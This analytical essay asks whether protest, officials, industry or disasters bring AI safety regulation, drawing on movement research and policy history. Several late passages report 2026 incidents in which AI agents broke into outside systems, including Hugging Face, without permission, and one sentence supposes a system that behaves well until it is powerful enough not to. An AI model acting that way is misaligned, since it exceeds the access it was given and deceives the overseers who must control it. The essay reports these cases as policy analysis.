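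On 21 November PauseAI's British branch marched to the prime minister's office in Downing Street. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the turnout in the hundreds. A reporter for the Russian news agency TASS put it at about a thousand, according to Podmoskovye Segodnya's *"Put AI on pause"*. If TASS was right, the march was about three times the size of the one in February and probably the largest single protest about AI safety so far. The October demonstrations may well have drawn more people in total. The Hollywood strikes of 2023 were far larger than either, but they were contract disputes in which AI was one of several issues.

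Campaigns against data centres seem to recruit more easily than campaigns for AI safety. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the 300 people who marched in London with a petition in one small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is unfair to the marchers, since signing takes a minute and marching takes most of a day. Turnout at meetings is better evidence, and some American towns had to move their meetings about data centres outdoors to fit everyone in.

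The AI protests so far have drawn a few hundred marchers, too few to make a government lose votes or a company lose working days. They therefore provide very little evidence of what a mass movement could achieve, and that evidence has to come from larger movements with other aims.

### Whether the protest caused the law

Showing that protests caused a law is much harder than finding a law that followed protests, because the same event can produce both. Suppose a factory poisons a river, residents march, and a legislator who has seen the dead fish then drafts a bill. The legislator might have drafted the same bill without the march.

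Jon Agnone's *Amplifying Public Opinion* (2007) compared the number of environmental laws that the United States Congress passed each year from 1960 to 1998 with the amount of environmental protest and the state of public opinion. Congress tended to pass more laws when there was more protest, and favourable public opinion seemed to have more effect when protest accompanied it. PauseAI hopes its protests will have a very similar effect.

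But the study compares only 39 years, and some of them were unusual in many ways. In 1969 an oil spill fouled the coast of California and a polluted river caught fire in Ohio. President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970, almost four months before millions of people took part in the first Earth Day. Agnone could control for some other influences, such as public opinion, but yearly totals make it hard to separate the effect of a march from the effect of the oil spill that prompted it.

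The same difficulty will arise with AI. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* notes that the November march followed a series of incidents, including one in July 2026 in which AI agents compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If Britain passes a strict AI law in 2027, campaigners can credit the march, but the incidents alone might have led to the law.

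To get around this, researchers look for something that changes the size of a protest but has no other connection with politics, usually rain. Suppose 100 similar towns each plan a rally for the same day, and it rains in half of them. The dry rallies draw 600 people on average and the wet ones 400. At the next election, the marchers' favourite party gets 2,000 more votes in the average dry town than in the average wet one. The weather did not depend on how angry each town was, so both groups should have been equally angry beforehand. The extra 200 marchers therefore seem to have produced the extra 2,000 votes, or ten for each extra marcher.

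Andreas Madestam and three other economists applied this method to the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and government spending, in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). Several hundred thousand people attended its first nationwide rallies on 15 April 2009. Rainier places vote differently from drier ones, so the economists compared counties where rain was about equally likely at that time of year. Where it was dry that day, more people came, the local movement was stronger afterwards, and the Republicans did better in the congressional elections of November 2010. Each additional protester brought the Republicans roughly seven to fourteen extra votes. Members of Congress from districts with large rallies also voted more conservatively.

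This is probably the best evidence that protest can change policy. It shows that a rally can do more than reveal opinions people already hold. The link between the first rally and the later strength of the local movement also supports PauseAI's emphasis on building an organisation.

The figure of seven to fourteen votes per protester may overstate the effect of crowd size, because rain may spoil speeches and television pictures as well as keep people at home. Some of the effect would then come from a better event rather than a bigger crowd. Even if the figure is right, protests of the present size would move few votes. At seven to fourteen votes each, the 300 marchers in London would have moved between 2,100 and 4,200 votes, or about three to six in each British constituency.

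The Tea Party also had advantages that a campaign for AI safety lacks. It mostly wanted the government to do less, and in the American system it is much easier to block a law than to pass one. It also worked through a party eager for its votes. PauseAI, by contrast, wants to remain nonpartisan because it fears that one party will oppose AI safety as soon as the other adopts it.

That may be difficult to avoid. Amy Kremer, one of the Tea Party's organisers, now leads Humans First, which sent a bus more than 8,000 miles around the United States to campaign for tighter rules on data centres and AI. Humans First began as an alliance of left and right and has since become a conservative group, according to Al Bayan's *Trump's base clashes with the tech giants and opposes "superintelligence"*. Many partners in the October walkout, such as the Women's March and Sunrise Movement, are on the left.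 If both camps keep growing, AI safety might gain support in both parties, but the camps might also ask for quite different laws.

Evidence from other movements is plentiful but biased towards success, because researchers mostly study movements that became large. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (2010), a review by Edwin Amenta and three fellow sociologists, found that most studies credited the largest movements with some influence, but that the research had not established how much movements matter. Campaigners choose their examples in a similar way. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the campaign against slavery, which quickly changed the minds of the British public. PauseAI wants to reach critical mass in two or three years, but the ban on the slave trade came 20 years after the campaign's main committee was founded in 1787, and abolishing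 slavery itself took about three more decades.

### What persuades people to act on AI

No study has yet used rainfall, or a similar source of chance variation in turnout, to measure the effect of an AI protest. Existing studies test how people respond to messages, and most measure opinions rather than behaviour.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the largest of these for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They tested whether talk of human extinction draws attention away from present problems such as biased software, as many critics of the safety field believe. In three online experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain were shown news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present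 harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

This removes one reason for groups with different concerns to avoid each other. It doesn't show that frightening headlines create activists, because a worry reported minutes after reading a headline may be gone a week later. The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, although campaigners were talking about it more.

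Social Change Lab has come closer to measuring action. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, where donors choose projects, its director wrote that there was "virtually no empirical research" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarises the randomised trial the Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the Lab measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage mobilised them most and was set at 100 on the Lab's scale. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

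The scale only ranks harms against each other, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act on it. Signing a petition during a survey is also far easier than joining an organisation. Still, the result suggests that a movement would recruit best on issues fairly different from those safety advocates care about most. Job losses illustrate the gap between worry and action, since they ranked second among the public's concerns in the Seismic Foundation's survey but scored only moderately on the Lab's scale. Transformer reports that the Lab also found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, though this may not make them willing to act.

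Social Change Lab registered its trial in advance, which makes it harder to choose convenient results afterwards. But the organisation advises campaigners, and its founder used to work with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, so a repeat of the trial by researchers with no stake in protest would be useful.

### Whether radical groups help or harm moderate ones

Most movements contain some people with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest. Sociologists call them the radical flank. They may help moderate groups by drawing attention to the issue and making moderate demands look reasonable by comparison, but they may also make the whole cause look dangerous.

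Insulate Britain is a common example of the first effect. In autumn 2021 its members sat on major roads, including the motorway around London, to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group later said it had failed to achieve its goals. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the blockades made home insulation a much more prominent issue, and that moderate groups were then able to win policy changes.

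The blockades may have helped, but as with the environmental laws, it is hard to say how much of the later policy they explain. Gas prices in Britain soared that autumn, which gave people a new reason to care about insulation.

Two studies give some support to the idea that radical groups can increase support for moderate ones. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described movements to 2,772 people in two experiments. Participants supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a group with radical tactics, but radical demands did not have this effect. Markus Ostarek, a co-author of Social Change Lab's report on AI, and three colleagues surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for a week in 2022. People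 who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Neither study measured whether any law changed.

Violent protest seems to provoke a backlash. *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow's study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, found that counties near nonviolent protests later voted 1.6% to 2.5% more Democratic in presidential elections. For the violent protests of 1968, Wasow used rainfall to separate their effect from other causes, and estimated that they moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%.

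AI protest groups have already been publicly associated with an alleged threat and a violent attack. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI condemned that attack too, and it forbids its members to break the law. But the 20-year-old man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in its public chat group over the previous two years, and news coverage of the attack named PauseAI.

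## The case that experts and officials can act without a mass movement

If governments were willing to act without a mass movement, campaigners would not need to risk a backlash. Political scientists have documented many officials who acted without a movement, and some people in the AI safety field would rather rely on such officials than on protest.

### Officials with aims of their own

Theories of elite concession and union power explain policy by outside pressure on the government. In *Bringing the State Back In* (1985), the sociologist Theda Skocpol writes that American social scientists reasoned this way for decades, even though they kept finding officials in their own studies who went well beyond what any group had demanded. Skocpol calls a state autonomous if it pursues goals that don't simply reflect the demands of social groups or classes. She distinguishes this from state capacity,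 which is the ability to achieve those goals. For example, a government might want to make AI safe but lack capacity because it employs nobody who can test a model.

Skocpol expects autonomous action mainly from career officials with few ties to the dominant businesses, and mainly in a crisis. It also seems more common in foreign affairs. She cites Stephen Krasner's study of how the American government treated companies that invested in raw materials abroad. The White House and the State Department were most likely to depart from what powerful companies wanted when military intervention or America's place in the world was at stake.

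Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Governments see it as a matter of national power, so presidents and prime ministers take a personal interest. But the same concern may make leaders want developers to go faster. Officials without business ties are also hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

Skocpol's clearest evidence from democracies is Hugh Heclo's history of pensions and unemployment insurance in Britain and Sweden. Heclo thought that governments spend much of their time working out what to do, or "puzzling", as well as responding to power. Parties and interest groups made demands only sporadically, when a crisis prompted them. Civil servants kept working on the problem between crises. They collected figures, studied other countries' policies and worked out why the last scheme had failed. Heclo concluded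 that in both countries civil servants had contributed more consistently to policy than parties or interest groups had.

Heclo's account is awkward for power resources theory, because Sweden is that theory's leading example. The two accounts may be compatible, though, if a strong labour movement determines how much a government spends on pensions and officials decide how the scheme works. The officials Heclo studied had earlier schemes to learn from. Officials working on frontier AI have much less past policy to learn from, and a government may not get a second attempt after a catastrophe.

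Peter Hall, in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), tested Heclo's idea on British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. Officials should be most likely to dominate in a technical field like this, in a country with a closed and hierarchical civil service. Officials did control the yearly adjustments to taxes and interest rates. With little outside pressure, they also introduced new instruments, such as the cash limits on public spending that the Treasury adopted in 1976.

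The biggest change of the period happened differently. Until the 1970s, governments had mainly tried to keep unemployment low, but by the early 1980s their priority was reducing inflation. A series of failures had damaged the Treasury's authority, and newspapers and financial firms had begun to debate alternatives. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives adopted one of them, monetarism, and won the 1979 election, although most British economists still disagreed with the theory.

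By analogy, officials could probably design better tests for AI systems or change a reporting threshold by themselves. Putting safety ahead of growth or military advantage would be a change of goals, and Hall's case suggests that this takes elected politicians and a public argument. But it doesn't suggest that a mass movement has to come first, since the trade unions, the largest mass organisations in Britain at the time, were on the losing side.

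### Officials who build their own support

Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) examines how some American agencies got their way against elected politicians between the Civil War and the 1920s. He calls an agency autonomous when politicians and organised interests defer to it even though they would have preferred something else. He argues that they defer when the agency is known for doing something nobody else can do and has supporters too varied for any one party to control.

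Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, wanted control of the national forest reserves so that he could charge for their use and restrict grazing. House Speaker Joseph Cannon opposed him. Pinchot publicised his bureau's expertise and built a coalition that included women's clubs, the Sierra Club and ranchers' organisations, and Congress gave him the reserves in 1905. The Interior Department, which lost them, had wide legal powers but little reputation and few allies.

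A year later Harvey Wiley, who ran the Department of Agriculture's Chemistry Bureau, won a national food and drug law after a twenty-year campaign. More than a hundred organisations supported him, including women's clubs, doctors and temperance campaigners. After the law passed, they defended his bureau against attempts to restrict it.

Scholars disagree about how much of this was Wiley's doing. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (2004), Law and Libecap credit reformers, producers who wanted an advantage over competitors, and journalists and their allies in the bureaucracy. In *The Politics of Purity*, Coppin and High argue that Wiley was secretly allied with firms that stood to gain from the law.

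These cases show that an official can take the initiative and bring existing organisations together, which counts against the view that pressure must start outside the state. But they are poor evidence that officials can do without civic groups, because Wiley needed those organisations to pass the law and to defend it afterwards, as one would expect if the durability claim is right. The head of an AI testing institute could try something similar with doctors, parents and banks.

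Such allies can also take over policy. Skocpol describes how agricultural experts in the American government designed new farm programmes in the 1930s without simply following the farm lobby. The programmes strengthened one lobbying group, the American Farm Bureau Federation, so much that it came to dominate farm policy and blocked the experts' later plans.

### Leicht's argument against building a movement

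Anton Leicht accepts that politicians respond to public opinion, but he opposes recruiting and organising a broad movement around AI safety. He argued in September 2025 that the field already has the two things it needs, expert credibility and real public support, and that an organised movement would endanger both.

Leicht thinks part of the problem is that useful policy requests change too quickly. The best rule depends, for example, on how good Chinese models are and on whether developers use their computing power to train models or to run them. A movement founded to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. Experts can quickly drop an outdated request, but supporters who joined a movement because of it may feel betrayed. The requests safety groups made in 2025, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers,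 were more realistic but too modest to attract mass support.

A movement also needs to know whether it is winning. Leicht compares AI with road safety, where campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everybody could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories may do harm. If public pressure leads a company to keep an advanced model for internal use, the company still has the model and outsiders know less about it.

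Leicht expects most people who join a movement to be worried about jobs, inequality, the environment or large technology companies rather than AI safety, and these concerns produce simpler demands. Once they dominate, he argues, a politician can satisfy the movement with a law that does little for safety. In Social Change Lab's trial, environmental damage made people far more willing to act than human extinction did, which suggests that he is right about who would join.

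His last argument is that sponsored support discredits genuine support. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that her voters care about an AI bill. If they do, there is an 80% chance that thousands of them will phone her office, and if they don't, the chance is 10%. If the calls come, she should raise her estimate to 89%. Now suppose that a well-funded campaign has a 60% chance of producing the same calls, whatever voters think. The chance of calls is then 92% if voters care and 64% if they don't, so the calls should raise her estimate only to 59%, and people who would have phoned anyway have less influence.

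Leicht thinks this nearly happened in 2025, when public opposition helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. If donors had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the opposition as bought. He also fears that politicians will blame research organisations for protesters' mistakes, especially if the same donors fund both.

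The argument about sponsored support is probably the strongest, but it applies to some groups much more than others. The senator lowers the estimate because money can produce phone calls, which it does more easily than it produces members who pay dues for years or nurses who vote to strike. PauseAI has also spent very little for a group said to be manufacturing public opinion.

Experts and officials face the other problems too. Laws go out of date as well, and the EU AI Act contains a computing threshold of the kind Leicht thinks a movement should not demand. A campaign could avoid this by asking for a regulator that can revise its own thresholds. Experts who lobby in private can't observe a fall in extinction risk either, so they could also spend years on measures that achieve nothing.

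Leicht's alternative is a mix of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular interest in AI. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by campaigning for laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Unions could do the same for jobs, and artists for copyright. A narrow group is harder for advocates of other causes to take over, and its mistakes do less damage to the safety field because the public doesn't see it as a safety group.

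Leicht's plan still involves mobilisation, because he wants these groups to provide "political muscle". He rejects a movement organised around AI safety but seems to accept something close to the contribution claim. It is less clear how his plan would produce limits on frontier AI. A law against abusive images can pass without affecting how anyone trains a more dangerous system, and a union that wins job protection may have no reason to keep campaigning.

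### Persuading the people who decide

A related proposal is to focus on the hundred to a thousand people whose beliefs decide AI policy, such as ministers, their advisers and senior officials. Its supporters say that most of these people have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. They point to a United Nations consultation on AI governance in which about 7% of the 1,534 submissions raised concerns about loss of control and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned extinction or something similar. Companies get far more of these people's time than civil society does. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior members of the European Commission held about AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

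The plan is to meet officials repeatedly, because one conversation rarely changes anyone's mind, and to have several independent people make the same case. This needs very few staff. In Canada, a single ControlAI employee brought together members of parliament from several parties, who signed a public statement and helped start hearings on superintelligence.

PauseAI's hypothetical member of the European Parliament, who believed her briefing but had no voters behind her, is a direct challenge to the view that experts and officials can act without a mass movement. Figures from the United States are consistent with either side. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, a number that had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. Only about three of them had introduced bills to deal with it. This may simply be because legislation takes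 longer than speeches. But if the number of believers keeps growing while the number of sponsors does not, members probably lack a political incentive to act rather than an understanding of the risk.

Reliance on access can also make advocates too cautious, a problem that protesters outside a company's offices don't have. About ten civil society organisations sent a joint submission to one international consultation that named no specific risks, because they feared officials would stop reading. Most of them had previously signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI.

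### Britain's AI Safety Institute

In 2023 several groups of scientists and executives warned publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe. Prime minister Rishi Sunak decided that Britain should lead the response. His government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April with an initial budget of £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, at an international summit that Sunak hosted. The institute tests advanced models and researches their dangers. Sunak, his advisers and outside experts started it when the campaign group PauseAI was a few months old.

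The institute belongs to the first level of regulation, which consists of advice and voluntary commitments. It cannot force a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. In April 2024 Politico reported that many companies had not given it access to their most advanced models before releasing them. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said many companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common procedures.

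Other governments quickly copied the idea. The United States created an institute during the same summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. That May, governments meeting in Seoul agreed to form a network of such institutes, and South Korea, Canada and Australia later set up theirs. The officials Heclo studied also paid close attention to foreign examples. Mass pressure does not easily explain this spread, because these countries have very different unions and civic groups.

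The British institute also survived the change of government in July 2024, when Labour won the election. The new government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which observers took as a sign that it would not work on bias or free speech. However, Britain has been reluctant to make voluntary testing a legal requirement, partly because ministers worry about slowing the industry. Experts gained a respected institution without a mass movement, but it cannot compel companies to cooperate.

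### Biden's executive order and the survival of the institutes

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 went further. White House staff drafted it after persuading leading developers to make voluntary safety commitments that summer. The order required anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power to tell the government about it, including how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. This binding duty to disclose belongs to the second level.

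Organised labour was active on AI that year, and the order also required the Labor Department to draw up principles for employers. But the Hollywood writers, on strike until September, wanted limits on studios' use of AI, which had little to do with reporting the training of frontier models. The order therefore seems to refute the strict claim as it applies to binding disclosure rules, at least in the United States.

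President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Supporters of a mass movement argue that gains won by insiders are always this fragile, because nobody outside the government will fight for them.

The history of the two institutes shows that insider gains can survive a change of government. The Biden administration announced the American institute within days of the order. It had a budget of only $10 million and no mass membership to defend it, yet it outlived the order. The British institute has also survived, and has now served under prime ministers from both main parties.

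But the American institute survived with a different purpose. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The administration renamed it again in October 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. As one would expect from Hall's findings, elected politicians chose what the institute's tests were for, though its staff could keep improving them.

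The institutes may also have survived because they demanded so little of the industry. A company that can refuse to cooperate has no strong reason to campaign for an institute's abolition, and may find free expert testing useful. The reporting duty, which was stronger, disappeared. This fits the durability claim, but the comparison covers very few cases. The duty's disappearance may be explained just as well by its basis in an executive order, since repealing a law would have taken a majority in Congress.

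### China's rules on AI services

China has no independent unions, yet its government imposed stronger rules than Britain or the United States. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. They apply to AI that generates text, images and other content. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator.

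In practice, the regulator can keep a chatbot off the market by refusing to register it, so the rules reach the third level, which is binding limits on what companies may release. The rules have also lasted. About 300 services had registered by the end of 2024, and a further duty to label AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

Officials started this process, although companies and academics commented on the draft and the final version was milder. China's only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party, so it would not count as independent even if it had asked for the rules.

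A defender of the strict claim could reply that these rules protect the state rather than the public, and this is largely true. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that encourages overthrowing the government. The rules do not cover systems that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model for its own use.

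China's AI rules also forbid discrimination, protect personal data and require companies to act against children's overuse of AI. Skocpol suggests that whenever officials act on their own initiative, they will tend to strengthen their own authority, even when the policy is sensible. Very little regulation anywhere would count if a self-interested motive disqualified it. China is therefore a counterexample to the claim that no state will bind AI companies until independent organisations mobilise, but it does not refute the narrower claim that states won't protect people from harms that do not threaten the state.

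China's delivery riders provide a partial test of whether officials will act without a mass movement. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps' algorithms set deadlines that riders could meet only by breaking traffic laws, and the article caused widespread anger. In February 2021 police detained Chen Guojiang, a rider and independent organiser who had brought together thousands of others through online chat groups. A year later, new rules on algorithms gave riders part of what they wanted by requiring platforms to protect workers' pay, hours and rest. The government may have feared unrest or responded to the article, but the internal records that could settle this are closed.

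Loss of control over AI is a different kind of danger because it would threaten the Communist Party along with everyone else. A government that regulates mainly to protect its own power could have good reason to prevent it without outside pressure. The exemption for unreleased systems suggests that loss of control was not Chinese officials' main worry in 2023.

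## The case that disasters or industry interests bring regulation

Officials who want to regulate a technology may have to wait years for the chance. A disaster can create that chance, and so can companies that decide they would be better off with rules. If either happens often enough, AI regulation could come about without anybody organising the public to demand it.

### How a disaster gets a law moving

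John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) to find out why an idea that Washington ignores one year can become law soon afterwards. He described three mostly separate "streams": problems that compete for officials' attention; proposals that specialists work out, often long before anyone wants them; and the political mood, which shifts with elections and public opinion. A law becomes likely when all three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so they mainly help people who already have a proposal and are looking for a problem to attach it to.

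A disaster mostly affects which problems get attention. A train crash makes rail safety urgent, but somebody still has to write a bill and give senators a reason to vote for it.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, harms a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at almost the same time. The people responsible therefore have no chance to explain the event away before the public hears of it. Birkland found that organised groups made a large difference to what followed. Seismologists and engineers had formed a community around earthquake safety and used each earthquake to argue for better preparation. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief money.

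So somebody has to be ready to use a disaster, but a professional society may do this as well as a mass movement.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children in the United States died after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The manufacturer, the S. E. Massengill Company, had dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. It had not tested the mixture for safety, and the food and drug law of 1906 did not require it to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had legal grounds to seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't.

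Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The Act required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. This was third-level regulation, a binding limit on what companies may release.

But the campaign for a new law was already five years old. Senator Royal Copeland had introduced a bill in 1933. FDA's *Part II* lists the new powers FDA officials wanted, including factory inspections and control over advertising. The officials also exhibited dangerous products. One display, described by the Milbank Memorial Fund, put letters from diabetics thanking the maker of a worthless remedy beside the same patients' death certificates. FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* says journalists and consumer organisations helped push "a reluctant Congress". After the elixir deaths, victims' mothers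 wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, and women's organisations pressed for the strongest possible law, according to the American Council on Science and Health.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, examines the case and describes a common "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with a law. The disaster helps to explain why Congress acted in 1938, but not why the law took the form it did. Congress could have responded to the same deaths by banning diethylene glycol or requiring companies to list every ingredient. The agriculture secretary, Henry Wallace, recommended licences for new drugs. Congress chose a weaker system, in which a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within sixty days (Henninger, *Drug Lag*). The FDA also failed to win authority over advertising,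 which a separate law gave to the Federal Trade Commission.

The next major drug law shows even more clearly that the remedy need not match the disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA's existing safety review had kept it off the American market. Congress still responded in 1962 by making companies prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety, not its effectiveness. Reformers already wanted that requirement, and the photographs of deformed babies gave them the votes. Carpenter's later history of the FDA, which the Reason Foundation reviewed, documents how agency officials also exploited such opportunities to widen their influence.

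The 1938 law is consistent with the strict claim, since women's and consumer groups had campaigned for years before it passed. But they didn't win it until people died, so their pressure alone was probably not enough. The case fits the contribution claim better. Congress might have passed a weaker law without the disaster, and might have banned only one solvent if groups and officials hadn't already been working on a bill. The Triangle factory fire and the Farmington mine explosion raise the same difficulty for workplace safety law.

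### A proposal to use AI accidents to win a ban

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne base a strategy for AI on the idea that disasters change policy. In *AI Survival Stories*, they consider how humanity might agree on a lasting ban on AI systems powerful enough to destroy it. They see serious obstacles, because governments disagree about whether the danger is real, the technology is tempting, and any country that stops may fall behind the others. They think an accident could help by convincing doubters and giving governments an obvious capability to ban jointly. They want safety advocates to prepare for "accident leveraging", using an accident or a near miss to get a ban.

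To bring about regulation, an accident would have to be big enough to frighten people, clearly caused by AI, and hard to blame on a fault that engineers could easily correct. Larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely.

They argue that preventing accidents might make a ban less likely. They imagine a safety technique that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts further development, and in 2040 the technique fails to stop a more powerful system, which destroys humanity. They suggest that people who take this seriously may have reason to favour making developers pay for harm after it occurs, rather than licensing them, because licensing would prevent some of the accidents that might lead to a ban.

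Replying in *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to knowingly make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, and a huge one may come too late. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to.

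Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use job losses. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch, and it would bring in unions and small businesses that currently have little interest in AI safety. But they think the losses would have to come quickly. If workers lose their jobs gradually, some will find new ones, governments can placate the rest with small concessions, and many will blame themselves. They therefore suggest that safety advocates might support faster automation in the short run. One group would speed up automation while another organised the workers it hurt, and the plan would probably fail if the workers found out. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious, though that description seems too mild.

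Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that they proposed working hard to turn an accident into policy when one happens, not causing one. They know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a field. The Luddites, who opposed textile machines in nineteenth-century England, failed. Their best exception is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that unemployed Americans have little influence over Chinese policy, so unrest in one country might only give another the lead.

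That answer makes their proposal more acceptable but less original. If advocates should still prevent every accident they can, the proposal amounts to having a bill ready when prevention fails, which is close to what Kingdon observed lobbyists doing decades ago. The objection about borders applies to accidents too, unless an accident frightens several governments at once.

### What the incidents of 2026 have led to

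Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had got into outside computer systems without permission, mostly during testing. These incidents give some idea of how governments respond to an AI accident.

The incidents fit Birkland's definition only partly. Nobody died, and the public often found out late. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says OpenAI officials had known for weeks that agents had taken over a German website but kept it quiet. The underlying problems also looked at least partly fixable. OpenAI announced stronger isolation for its research systems and wider monitoring, although it said technical work inside companies would not be enough.

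Congress reacted quickly, but only with proposals. Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow down or shut down a system. This would be third-level regulation. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have covered the breach that prompted it, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

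Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was in preparation before the incidents and grew out of a draft from June. It would require transparency, outside audits and incident reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would give Washington that power. The draft would also override state AI laws.

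Some later bills go further. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) describes companion bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause the training of systems above a set amount of computing power until a federal review process exists. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed that the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, much as drug companies could after sixty days under the 1938 law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts this proposal with President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary access for government testers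 and ruled out compulsory licensing.

By late November Congress had enacted none of these bills, but the political mood had changed a good deal. In the spring, Financial Times' *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* had predicted that companies would defeat regulation and observed that voters weren't pushing for it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll from November's congressional elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The Democrats won both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, read the result as an apparent mandate to address AI, but found it unclear what form that would take.

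The poll is poor evidence that the incidents changed votes, because it asked about AI and data centres together. Voters also passed dozens of local measures against data centres, and Landes attributes these mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

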